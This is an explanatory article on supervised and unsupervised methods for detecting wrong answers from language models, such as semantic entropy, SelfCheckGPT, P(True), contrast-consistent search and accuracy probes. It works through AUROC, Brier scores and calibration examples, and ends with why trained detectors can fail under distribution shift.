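# Detecting AI model errors with and without labelled mistakes, and why trained detectors can fail on new kinds of question

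## What an error detector does and where labels enter

Error detection for AI models means estimating how likely each of a model's answers is to be wrong. It is needed because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn, but a stranger who asked only once would have had nothing to check the answer against.

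An error detector scores each of a model's answers by how likely it is to be wrong. A person or a program can then act on the score, for example by withholding the answer or looking the matter up. Most papers call the task hallucination detection, though their definitions of hallucination differ. Their experiments mostly use open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and read. These models are usually far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026.

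The three birthdays illustrate one kind of evidence a detector can use, which is whether the answer changes when the model is asked again. A detector can also use evidence from inside the model. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a hidden state as input. An accuracy probe is trained to predict whether the model's answer is correct, so somebody must first collect answers with labels marking them right or wrong.

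A supervised detector is fitted to answers marked right or wrong, and the accuracy probe is the standard example. An unsupervised detector computes its score without such marks. One example is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers vary in meaning. A detector can use other kinds of labels and still be unsupervised. Semantic entropy needs a second model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and that model may have been trained on sentence pairs that people labelled for meaning, but nobody has marked which of the answers are true.

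### Errors that change and errors that repeat

Asking a model the same question again exposes only the errors that vary between answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call these errors confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model is asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Under identical instructions, it sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answers KRAS G12D. Asking the question ten times is likely to reveal the disagreement.

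A repeated error is a wrong answer that the model gives again and again. Farquhar and colleagues attribute such errors to other causes, such as false training data and systematic failures of reasoning, and do not expect their method to catch them. Popular misconceptions are the usual example. Models learn them from human writing and, according to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), assert them confidently, so agreement between repeated answers does not prove that they are true. Some errors are only partly consistent. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 every time, though the correct answer is 1. Because the wrong answers were spread over only two values, a detector based on disagreement could score them as only mildly uncertain.

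Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word confabulation differently. They reserve it for confident errors that persist under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any of those changes produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, which would include the sotorasib mistake. The birthday error could be a confabulation in both senses, since the dates varied and none was right. The 2024 sense matters for detectors that work by asking the question again.

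### Measuring a detector

Suppose a model answers six questions, three correctly and three incorrectly, and two detectors score each answer. Detector B gives each answer one tenth of the score that detector A gives it.

| Answer | In truth | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.04 |
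| 5 | right | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 6 | right | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher error score than a random right one. Three wrong answers and three right ones make nine pairs. Answers 1 and 2 each outscore all three right answers, which puts six pairs in the correct order. Answer 4 outscores answers 5 and 6 but not answer 3, which adds two more, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A tie counts as half a pair (*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, 2026), so a detector that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5, no better than guessing. A perfect detector gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and A and B order the answers identically, so both get 0.89.

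The two sets of scores are very different when read as probabilities. A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the answers it rates at 30% risk turn out to be wrong. Detector A's scores average 0.5, and half the answers are wrong, so its scores match the error rate at least on average. Detector B's scores average 0.05, which implies an error rate of 5% when the actual rate is 50%.

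The Brier score puts a number on this. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Detector A scores 0.15 and detector B scores 0.44, which is worse than the 0.25 from assigning a probability of 0.5 to every answer. That constant guess would be calibrated, because it matches the overall error rate exactly, but it would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score also depends on how many answers are wrong. Assigning the overall error rate to every answer scores 0.25 when half the answers are wrong but 0.09 when one in ten is. This is why Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, warn against comparing raw Brier scores between models of different accuracy.

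Real detectors can rank well and still give bad probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it could answer a given question. When trained only on trivia and tested on arithmetic, the predictor ranked questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score was 0.19. When the training included arithmetic, the AUROC, which had little room to improve, rose to 0.99, while the Brier score improved to 0.04. Published figures seldom help users judge a model's probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

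Rejection accuracy, the share of right answers among those left after refusing the riskiest, is the most direct measure of what a user gains from a detector. In the table, accuracy starts at 50%. Refusing answer 1 raises it to 60%, and refusing answer 2 as well raises it to 75%. Answer 3 is right, so refusing it lowers accuracy to 67%. Refusing answer 4 leaves two answers, both right. Farquhar and colleagues summarise these results by the area under the rejection accuracy curve, which depends more heavily than AUROC on the model's initial accuracy. Pacchiardi and colleagues set a tolerated error rate and measure how many questions the system can still answer. At a tolerance of 20%, the model in the table can answer two of its six questions.

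Detectors A and B have the same rejection accuracy when the user refuses answers by rank. A user who instead refuses every answer with a stated risk above 20% will refuse five of the six answers with A and none with B.

### Three ways the data can change

These measurements hold for the data they were made on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was fitted to and the data it is used on. An in-distribution test uses data like the training data, and an out-of-distribution test uses data unlike it. Here x stands for the features a detector reads, such as a hidden state, and y for whether the answer is wrong. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes three forms of shift, which apply to error detection as follows.

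- The questions change (covariate shift): a detector fitted to trivia meets arithmetic, but any given x still carries the same risk of error.
- The error rate changes (label shift): the model now gets four answers in ten wrong instead of one in ten, but wrong answers and right answers each look as they did before.
- The relation between features and errors changes (concept shift): long answers were usually the wrong ones in the training data, and in use the short ones are.

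When only the questions change, a detector that had learned the true risk of error for every input x would still give correct probabilities. A real detector has learned that risk only for inputs like its training examples and has to extrapolate to others, so its probabilities there can be wrong.

A change in the error rate alone does not affect AUROC, because AUROC compares the scores of wrong answers with those of right ones, and the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. But the detector's probabilities become wrong, by an amount that can be calculated with Bayes' rule. If a feature is four times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, and one answer in ten is wrong, then an answer with that feature is wrong with probability 0.1 × 4 / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9), or 31%. If four in ten are wrong, the probability rises to 73%, but a detector calibrated on the first set of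 answers would still report 31%.

Concept shift can reverse the ranking. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes it as the hardest form of shift for any method that learns from examples, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation it has learned. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap while the pictures stay the same, so unlabelled pictures would not reveal the change. Any guarantee that a detector will work on new data therefore depends on some assumption about how the new data differ.

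The way people collect training data can cause this problem. The textbook describes a company its authors once advised, which was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had blood samples from patients and had collected healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without measuring the disease. An error detector can similarly learn a shortcut, a feature that goes with errors in the training data but does not indicate errors in general.

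### Four places where labels enter

Testing a detector always requires labels, because none of the measures above can be computed without knowing which answers were wrong. "Unsupervised" describes only how the detector produces its score, and even that can depend on labels in several ways.

Labels can enter through training, as with the accuracy probe, or through the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method called P(True), in which the language model reads a proposed answer to a question, often beside other answers it has produced. The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to that answer being true. The method requires no retraining, but when Farquhar and colleagues ran it as a comparison, they put up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, each with its correct verdict, so they described it as supervised "in-context".

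Labels can also enter through tuned settings, where they are easier to overlook. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) presents a detector that learns from a model's unlabelled answers and requires no extra human annotation. It sorts the answers into probable truths and probable errors by the geometry of their hidden states, then trains a classifier on these provisional groups. Du and colleagues used a separate validation set of 100 question–answer pairs to choose which layer to read, how many directions in the hidden states to use, and where to divide the two groups. Choosing settings by how well they detect errors requires knowing which of those answers were wrong.

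*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026), a paper on combining the answers of several AI systems, applies a stricter standard and counts any method that uses labels to choose a setting as "not label-free". Shuffling or erasing the correct answers does not change the predictions of the paper's own method. The same test is a useful check for any detector described as unsupervised, provided the person running it chooses the settings again after changing the labels.

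The last step is to choose a threshold, the score at which to reject an answer. AUROC doesn't require one, so a paper can report excellent results without choosing it. Anyone who uses the detector in practice does have to choose, and they can't tell what error rate a semantic entropy of 1.2, for example, corresponds to without checking scores against answers marked right or wrong. The same problem arises in anomaly detection, the search for unusual stretches in streams of data. *DQS* (2025) reports that many publications in that field call their methods unsupervised but set the threshold with labelled data, which technically makes the methods supervised. In *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) observe that uncertainty scores typically need calibrated thresholds, and ask researchers to report the source of supervision along with the result.

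How much a few labels matter depends on whether they are used to set a threshold or train a probe. A threshold is a single number, whereas a linear probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 4,096 weights, one for each number in the hidden state. A system that uses a semantic entropy threshold chosen on trivia may refuse far too many arithmetic answers, or far too few, but the threshold cannot change how semantic entropy ranks them. A probe's weights determine how it ranks answers, so a probe fitted to the wrong data can rank them incorrectly.

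## How the two kinds of detector compute a score

### Token probabilities

The simplest unsupervised scores use probabilities that a language model already computes when it writes. The model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain why these probabilities are related to errors. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability if its training text mentions him often. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so whichever one the model writes is close to a guess.

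For an answer of J tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_J, two common error scores are:

average = −(1/J) Σ ln pⱼ

maximum = the largest value of −ln pⱼ

Some papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average and ranks answers in the same order.

Suppose a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", with one token per word. It gives "Hartford" a probability of 0.30 and every other word 0.99. The average negative log-probability (natural log) is 0.21 and the maximum is 1.20. If the model then adds six more words at 0.99 each, the average falls to 0.11, although "Hartford" is no more likely than before, while the maximum stays at 1.20. However, the maximum can come from a word unrelated to the facts, such as an unusual adjective in a correct answer.

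Token entropy includes the tokens that the model could have written but didn't, which both previous scores ignore. At each position, it is −Σ p(w) ln p(w), summed over all the tokens w in the vocabulary, and the detector takes the average or the maximum over positions. If "Hartford" has a probability of 0.30 and one other token has the remaining 0.70, the entropy is 0.61. If a hundred other tokens share the 0.70 equally, the entropy is 3.83.

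Entropy can also describe whole answers. For a question x and possible answers s, it is

PE(x) = −Σ P(s|x) ln P(s|x)

where P(s|x) is the product of the answer's token probabilities. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. The entropy is 0 if the model always writes the same answer, and it rises as the probability spreads over more answers.

Plain entropy treats every wording as a different answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.3 and "France's capital Paris" with probability 0.2. The entropy is 1.03 nats. It would also be 1.03 nats for a model that answered "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille" with the same probabilities, though only the second model's uncertainty is about which city is the capital.

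Length distorts the result too. Each extra token lowers an answer's probability, so longer answers tend to contribute more to the entropy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use length normalisation, which replaces the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities with their mean. They report that it works fairly well in practice but has little theoretical justification.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy solves the wording problem by grouping answers that mean the same thing before computing the entropy. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure has four steps.

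1. **Sample.** The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the likeliest token, so all ten answers would normally be identical and the entropy would be 0 for every question. At temperature 1, it draws tokens according to the probabilities it has computed. Farquhar and colleagues keep out very unlikely tokens by limiting each draw to the 50 likeliest, and among those to the ones that make up the top 90% of the probability.

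2. **Cluster.** Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true as well. One direction isn't enough. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but the reverse does not hold. A second model makes these judgments with the question in view, since the single word "Paris" states nothing by itself. For answers of a sentence, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which had to choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral.

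3. **Add the probabilities.** The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of the sampled answers that express it: P(c|x) = Σ P(s|x) over the answers s in cluster c. The program then divides each sum by the total for all clusters, so that the results add up to 1.

4. **Take the entropy.** The score is the entropy over meanings:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) ln P(c|x)

The division in the third step is necessary partly because ten samples don't cover every possible answer, and partly because length normalisation gives an answer the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is usually much larger than their product. If two wordings of the same answer got 0.8 each, their cluster would have a "probability" of 1.6 without the division.

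Some services return text without token probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues propose a discrete version, which estimates the probability of a meaning as the share of sampled answers that express it. They found that it performs about as well as the full version.

Suppose ten answers to the question about the cancer drug sotorasib split into six for KRAS G12C, three for KRAS G12D and one for some other protein. The discrete semantic entropy is

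−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten answers get the highest possible score, ln 10 or 2.30, when they all have different meanings. The calculation uses only the sizes of the clusters, so ten answers with the same meaning score 0 whether they are right or wrong. If six answers had named KRAS G12D and three KRAS G12C, the score would still be 0.90, even though the most common answer would be wrong. DeepSeek-V3's wrong counts of the Ds in DEEPSEEK took only two values, so they could score at most ln 2, or 0.69, which is lower than the score of the mostly correct sotorasib answers.

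Semantic entropy is a score for the question rather than for any particular answer. Farquhar and colleagues calculate it from ten answers to the same question. They generate one more answer at a temperature of 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best attempt, and mark only that one right or wrong. The entropy would be the same whichever answer the user saw.

The score also depends on how finely the second model distinguishes meanings. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The procedure put the two kinds of answer into separate clusters and predicted a confabulation, although the answers agreed for most purposes.

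A paragraph is harder to score than a sentence because two correct biographies of the same person may mention different facts. To score biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split the text into factual claims and, for each claim, write six questions it could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times without seeing the claim, giving 18 new answers per claim. For each question, the program computed the entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results over the six questions. If more than half the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program assigned the maximum uncertainty.

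Even for short answers, the method takes a lot of computation. The clustering program compares each answer with one member of every existing cluster. Ten answers with the same meaning require nine comparisons, but ten with different meanings require 45, and each comparison may need a check in both directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) describes a way to estimate the entropy from fewer samples. With two samples, the discrete version gives a score of 0 if they agree and 0.69 if they don't. Agreement between two samples is weak evidence that a hundred would agree, so a score of 0 is often too low.

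Ciosek and colleagues' estimator starts with a range of plausible distributions over meanings and updates it with each new answer. It also uses the fact that a meaning is at least as probable as all its sampled wordings combined. If a single sampled answer has a probability of 0.95, that sample is enough to show that the entropy is low. The estimator keeps sampling until its estimate of the entropy is precise enough, so it takes more samples for questions where the answers vary. It matched the error detection of the original estimators with 59% as many samples. Ciosek and colleagues used 200 questions per dataset to learn how many meanings to expect, but they didn't need to mark any answers right or wrong.

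### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT also samples repeated answers, but it scores the particular answer that the user sees, sentence by sentence. In the experiments of Manakul and colleagues, GPT-3 wrote a main answer at temperature 0 and then 20 more at temperature 1. In one version of the method, a second model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts a given sentence of the main answer. The sentence's score is the average over the N samples:

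S(i) = (1/N) Σ P(sample n contradicts sentence i)

This method gives different scores to the ten sotorasib answers, which semantic entropy treats alike. If the second model judged every pair correctly and with certainty, "KRAS G12C" would score 0.4, because four of the ten answers contradict it. "KRAS G12D" would score 0.7, and the remaining answer 0.9. Both methods miss a false sentence that the model repeats in every sample, because it scores 0.

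Another version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. This can penalise true details, because a sample that leaves out a person's birthplace doesn't support a sentence about it. The contradiction version avoids this problem in principle, since leaving something out is not a contradiction. The support version also needs a capable language model. Manakul and colleagues found that a smaller GPT-3 model and LLaMA, an open model, could not do this task.

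They tested three other ways of comparing the texts. One measures how closely each sentence in the main answer resembles the most similar sentence in each sample. Another generates multiple-choice questions from the main answer and checks whether the samples lead to the same choices. The last counts how often words and short phrases occur across the samples, which roughly substitutes for token probabilities when a service does not provide them. All of these versions work from text alone.

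### P(True)

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer being true. In Kadavath and colleagues' format, the prompt contains the question and a proposed answer, followed by two options, (A) True and (B) False. The program reads the probability that the next token will be A, without generating a reply, and subtracts it from one to get the error score. Because the two labels are fixed, the probability is no longer spread over different wordings of the same answer.

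The method is unsupervised when the prompt contains no solved examples, but Kadavath and colleagues found that its probabilities were then badly calibrated and typically close to 50%. One difficulty is that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written the answers.

Solved examples make the method supervised. They mainly improve calibration and have less effect on the ranking of answers. The versions with and without solved examples go by the same name, so when comparing papers it matters which one each paper used. Farquhar and colleagues included solved examples. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, tested a version without them, which it calls self-evaluation.

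Kadavath and colleagues also let the model see several of its own answers before judging one of them. In their example, the model must judge whether James Monroe is the correct answer to "Who was the third president of the United States?" The prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas": Thomas Jefferson twice, and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The model can use the disagreement between these answers as well as what it has learned about presidents. Seeing several answers improved the judgments on all the short-answer tasks but helped less with long answers, such as computer programs.

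If a service hides token probabilities, the program can ask the same true-or-false question repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 ten times and used the share of "yes" replies. A simpler alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Li and colleagues also tested this, assigning a confidence of 0.5 if the program couldn't find a number in the reply.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

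Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, fits a probe without using labels for truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed it for questions with two possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals?" The program writes the question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". If the question is a clear yes-or-no question, one of the two statements must be true and the other false, even if nobody knows which is which.

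The model reads both statements, and the program records a hidden state for each. The two hidden states differ most obviously because one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which doesn't indicate whether either statement is true. To remove this difference, the program averages the hidden states of all the "Yes" statements and subtracts that average from each one. It does the same for the "No" statements.

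The probe then turns each adjusted hidden state h into a probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(θ·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ contains one weight for each number in the hidden state, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Writing p⁺ for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement, training chooses θ and b to make this loss as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

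loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if at least one of them is near 0. Three possible results for a pair of statements show why neither term is enough alone.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

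A probe trained with only the first term could give every statement a score of 0.5, and one trained with only the second could score every statement as false. Training with both terms favours a probe that scores one statement in each pair as true and the other as false.

After training, the probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. This probability can be used to detect errors. If the model answered "Yes", its error score is one minus that probability.

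The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gives 0.1 and 0.9 for a pair of statements has the same loss as one that gives 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways round and reported the higher accuracy, which requires labels for the test questions. They also describe a way to choose the direction without labels, at least in principle, using statements joined with "and". Li and colleagues used labels from their training data for this one decision, so neither paper tested CCS entirely without labels.

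A more serious difficulty is that nothing in the loss refers to truth. Any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair would satisfy it, such as agreement with an opinion expressed in the prompt. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method assumes truth is the most prominent difference left once the Yes–No difference is removed.

### Accuracy probes

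An accuracy probe can have the same mathematical form as a CCS probe, but it learns from answers already marked right or wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) describe how to build such a training set in their paper *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They start with questions that have reference answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" with the reference "Hartford". The model answers each question in its own words, and a program compares each answer with the reference and marks it right or wrong. The labels apply only to the model that wrote the answers, since a different model would make different mistakes.

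Comparing the model's answer with a reference answer can introduce errors. Orgad and colleagues usually counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative. This rule rejected some correct answers on one dataset, so they used a language model to mark the answers there. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference. Either way, the label records agreement with a reference, which isn't always the same as truth. If the reference gives only a year and the model gives a full date, a strict marker might reject a correct answer, and the probe would then learn from that mistake.

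The standard probe is a logistic regression. With y = 1 for a wrong answer and y = 0 for a right one, it estimates the risk of error from a hidden state h as

P(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The product w·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. If w·h + b is 0, the estimated risk is 50%. If it is 2, the risk is 88%, and if it is −2, the risk is 12%. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise the cross-entropy loss over n marked answers, where pᵢ is the estimated risk for answer i:

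loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

A wrong answer with an estimated risk of 88% adds 0.13 to the sum, while one with an estimated risk of 12% adds 2.1, so the detector's confident mistakes add a lot to the sum.

A probe has so many weights that it can easily fit the training data too closely. Farquhar and colleagues trained their probes on 400 answers per dataset, far fewer than the 4,096 weights of a probe on the smallest Llama 2 model. A linear probe of that size can generally separate 400 answers perfectly, even if the labels are random. Orgad and colleagues used up to 10,000 training answers per dataset and a standard penalty on large weights. The penalty makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual answers, but it doesn't prevent the probe from learning a shortcut that appears throughout the training data instead of a real sign of error.

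### Which hidden state to read

A model computes a separate hidden state for every token at every layer. A model with 32 layers that writes a 20-token answer produces 640 hidden states, not counting those for the question. Whoever builds the probe has to choose which one it takes as input.

For each token position, Orgad and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on a validation set of marked answers, usually a middle or later layer. Farquhar and colleagues used the final hidden state. Li and colleagues, by default, averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of the answer.

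The token a probe reads determines what it can detect. A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of the question can't depend on the answer that follows. A probe at that point can estimate whether the model is likely to get the question right, but it must give the same score to "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" as answers to the same question. A probe at the last token of the answer can distinguish them, but by then the text may have moved on to something else, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…"

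Orgad and colleagues therefore read the hidden state at "Hartford". They define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, ignoring any later text. When they tried every position, the probes worked well immediately after the question, became less accurate as the answer began, and did best at the exact answer. The probes improved again towards the end of the text but stayed below that peak. With Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. If the exact answer had several tokens, the last one worked better than the first.

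To find these tokens when a question has only a few possible answers, a program can search the text for each answer. For open questions, Orgad and colleagues first searched for the reference answer, which isn't available in ordinary use. If the text didn't contain it, they asked Mistral-7b-instruct to copy out the short answer, trying up to five times, and dropped the question if this failed. In a separate trial on 1,000 trivia questions, four models each extracted the short answers from their own text, succeeding 95% to 99% of the time.

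The same idea can improve token-probability scores. In the Hartford example, using the probability of "Hartford" alone would prevent the other words from diluting the average. Orgad and colleagues also tested this, and it helped in many cases but not all.

### P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", on trivia and tested it on arithmetic. This supervised detector takes only the question as input, before the model has written an answer.

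The labels came from having the model answer each training question 30 times at temperature 1 and marking every answer. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, the question went into the training data 30 times, with 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". For these copies, the cross-entropy loss is −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "I know". The loss is smallest when 20/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3, the actual share of right answers. The 30 yes-or-no labels therefore work as a single soft label, a target that can lie between 0 and 1. With only one answer per question, the same question would be labelled either 0 or 1, depending on chance.

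Kadavath and colleagues added a small extra output, called a value head, to the model and trained the entire model along with it. They read the prediction from this head at the last token of the question. P(IK) training can change the hidden states to make the prediction easier, whereas an accuracy probe leaves the model as it is and can use only what the hidden states already contain. They also tried training the model to state its confidence in words, from 0% to 100%. They hoped this would work better on new kinds of question when the prompt included examples, but early experiments showed no major gains.

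A model can have a high P(IK) without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. About three quarters of the integers in that range are composite, so a model that picked an integer from it at random would get a P(IK) of about 0.75. The training could also teach the model which questions are hard in general, rather than which ones it can answer.

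### What each method needs

Li and colleagues classify detectors by how much access to the model they need. Black-box methods use only text, grey-box methods also use token probabilities, and white-box methods use internal values such as hidden states. People who use a commercial model through an online service often get only the text, so they can't use accuracy probes or CCS on it.

Supervised detectors use most of their computation during training. Training a probe on 10,000 marked answers requires generating those answers once, but scoring a new answer then takes very little computation. Semantic entropy needs no training, but at ten samples per question, it generates 10,000 answers for every 1,000 questions it scores. When Li and colleagues timed detectors on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, those that generated repeated answers were consistently the slowest. Researchers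 have also trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids most of the extra computation.

The table shows what each method needs to score one short answer with the settings from the original papers. It leaves out the labels needed to test a detector or choose a threshold.

| Method | Answers marked right or wrong | Access to the model | Extra answers generated | Other computation per answer |
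|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | Token probabilities | None | An average or a maximum |
| Semantic entropy | None | Token probabilities, or text alone for the discrete version | 10 | 9 to 45 comparisons of meaning |
| SelfCheckGPT | None | Text | 20 | 20 comparisons per sentence |
| P(True) without solved examples | None | Probability of one token | None, or 4 if the prompt lists other answers | One reading of a short prompt |
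| P(True) with solved examples | Up to 20 | Probability of one token | None, or 4 to 10 if the prompt lists other answers | One reading of a long prompt |
| CCS | None to fit the probe, some to choose its direction | Hidden states | None | One reading each of the "Yes" and "No" statements |
| Accuracy probe | Hundreds to thousands | Hidden states | None | One weighted sum, plus a search for the exact answer if the probe reads it |
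| P(IK) | 30 for each training question | Full access, to retrain the model | None | One reading of the question by the retrained model |

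## What theory says about learning to detect errors

A supervised detector relies on the relation between features and errors in its training data still holding in use. If most of the model's mistakes in that data were in chemistry, the detector may learn to give chemistry answers high error scores, which helps only while the model remains worse at chemistry than at other subjects. An unsupervised detector has no marked answers to learn from, so its designers build in an assumption, usually that wrong answers vary more than right ones.

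### A detector that reads only the topic

Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions, 10 of them wrongly, and 100 chemistry questions, 50 of them wrongly. A detector uses only the topic and gives every chemistry answer a higher error score than every geography answer. Pairing each of the 60 wrong answers with each of the 140 right ones gives 8,400 pairs. The table counts these pairs for the training data and for a later period when the two topics' error rates have swapped.

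| Wrong answer | Right answer | Order of scores | Pairs in training | Pairs after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Geography | Correct | 50 × 90 = 4,500 | 10 × 50 = 500 |
| Geography | Chemistry | Reversed | 10 × 50 = 500 | 50 × 90 = 4,500 |
| Geography | Geography | Tied | 10 × 90 = 900 | 50 × 50 = 2,500 |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | Tied | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 10 × 90 = 900 |

Each of the 3,400 ties counts as half a correctly ranked pair, so the training AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or 0.74. Within each topic every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50, and the detector does not separate wrong chemistry answers from right ones. An in-distribution test would still give 0.74 unless it scored each topic separately. An audit of RAGTruth, a collection of marked answers, found a real case of this.

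After the swap, the AUROC is (500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or 0.26. If a user refuses all the chemistry answers, the error rate among the remaining answers falls from 30% to 10% before the swap but rises from 30% to 50% after it.

The swap is a concept shift for this detector because the same feature now corresponds to a different risk of error. A detector that also used some sign of the model's uncertainty about each answer might have learned a relation that held in both periods.

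### A bound on errors after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it learns from one distribution, the source, and meets another in use, the target. The limit applies to an error detector once a threshold turns its scores into verdicts of right or wrong. For any detector in a given class, such as all linear probes on one layer:

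target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of mistaken verdicts on data like the training data. Held-out marked answers are enough to measure it.

The divergence d measures how different source and target inputs are, based on how often detectors in this class disagree with each other. Any two detectors have one rate of disagreement on source data and another on target data. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of detectors, is ½d. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate d. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more easily the classifier separates them, the larger the divergence.

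The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single detector in the class can achieve. It is small if some detector in the class works well on both.

The proof compares the trained detector with the best joint detector, which achieves λ. On target data, the trained detector can be wrong only where the joint detector is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on target data is at most ½d higher than on source data. On source data, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these quantities gives the bound.

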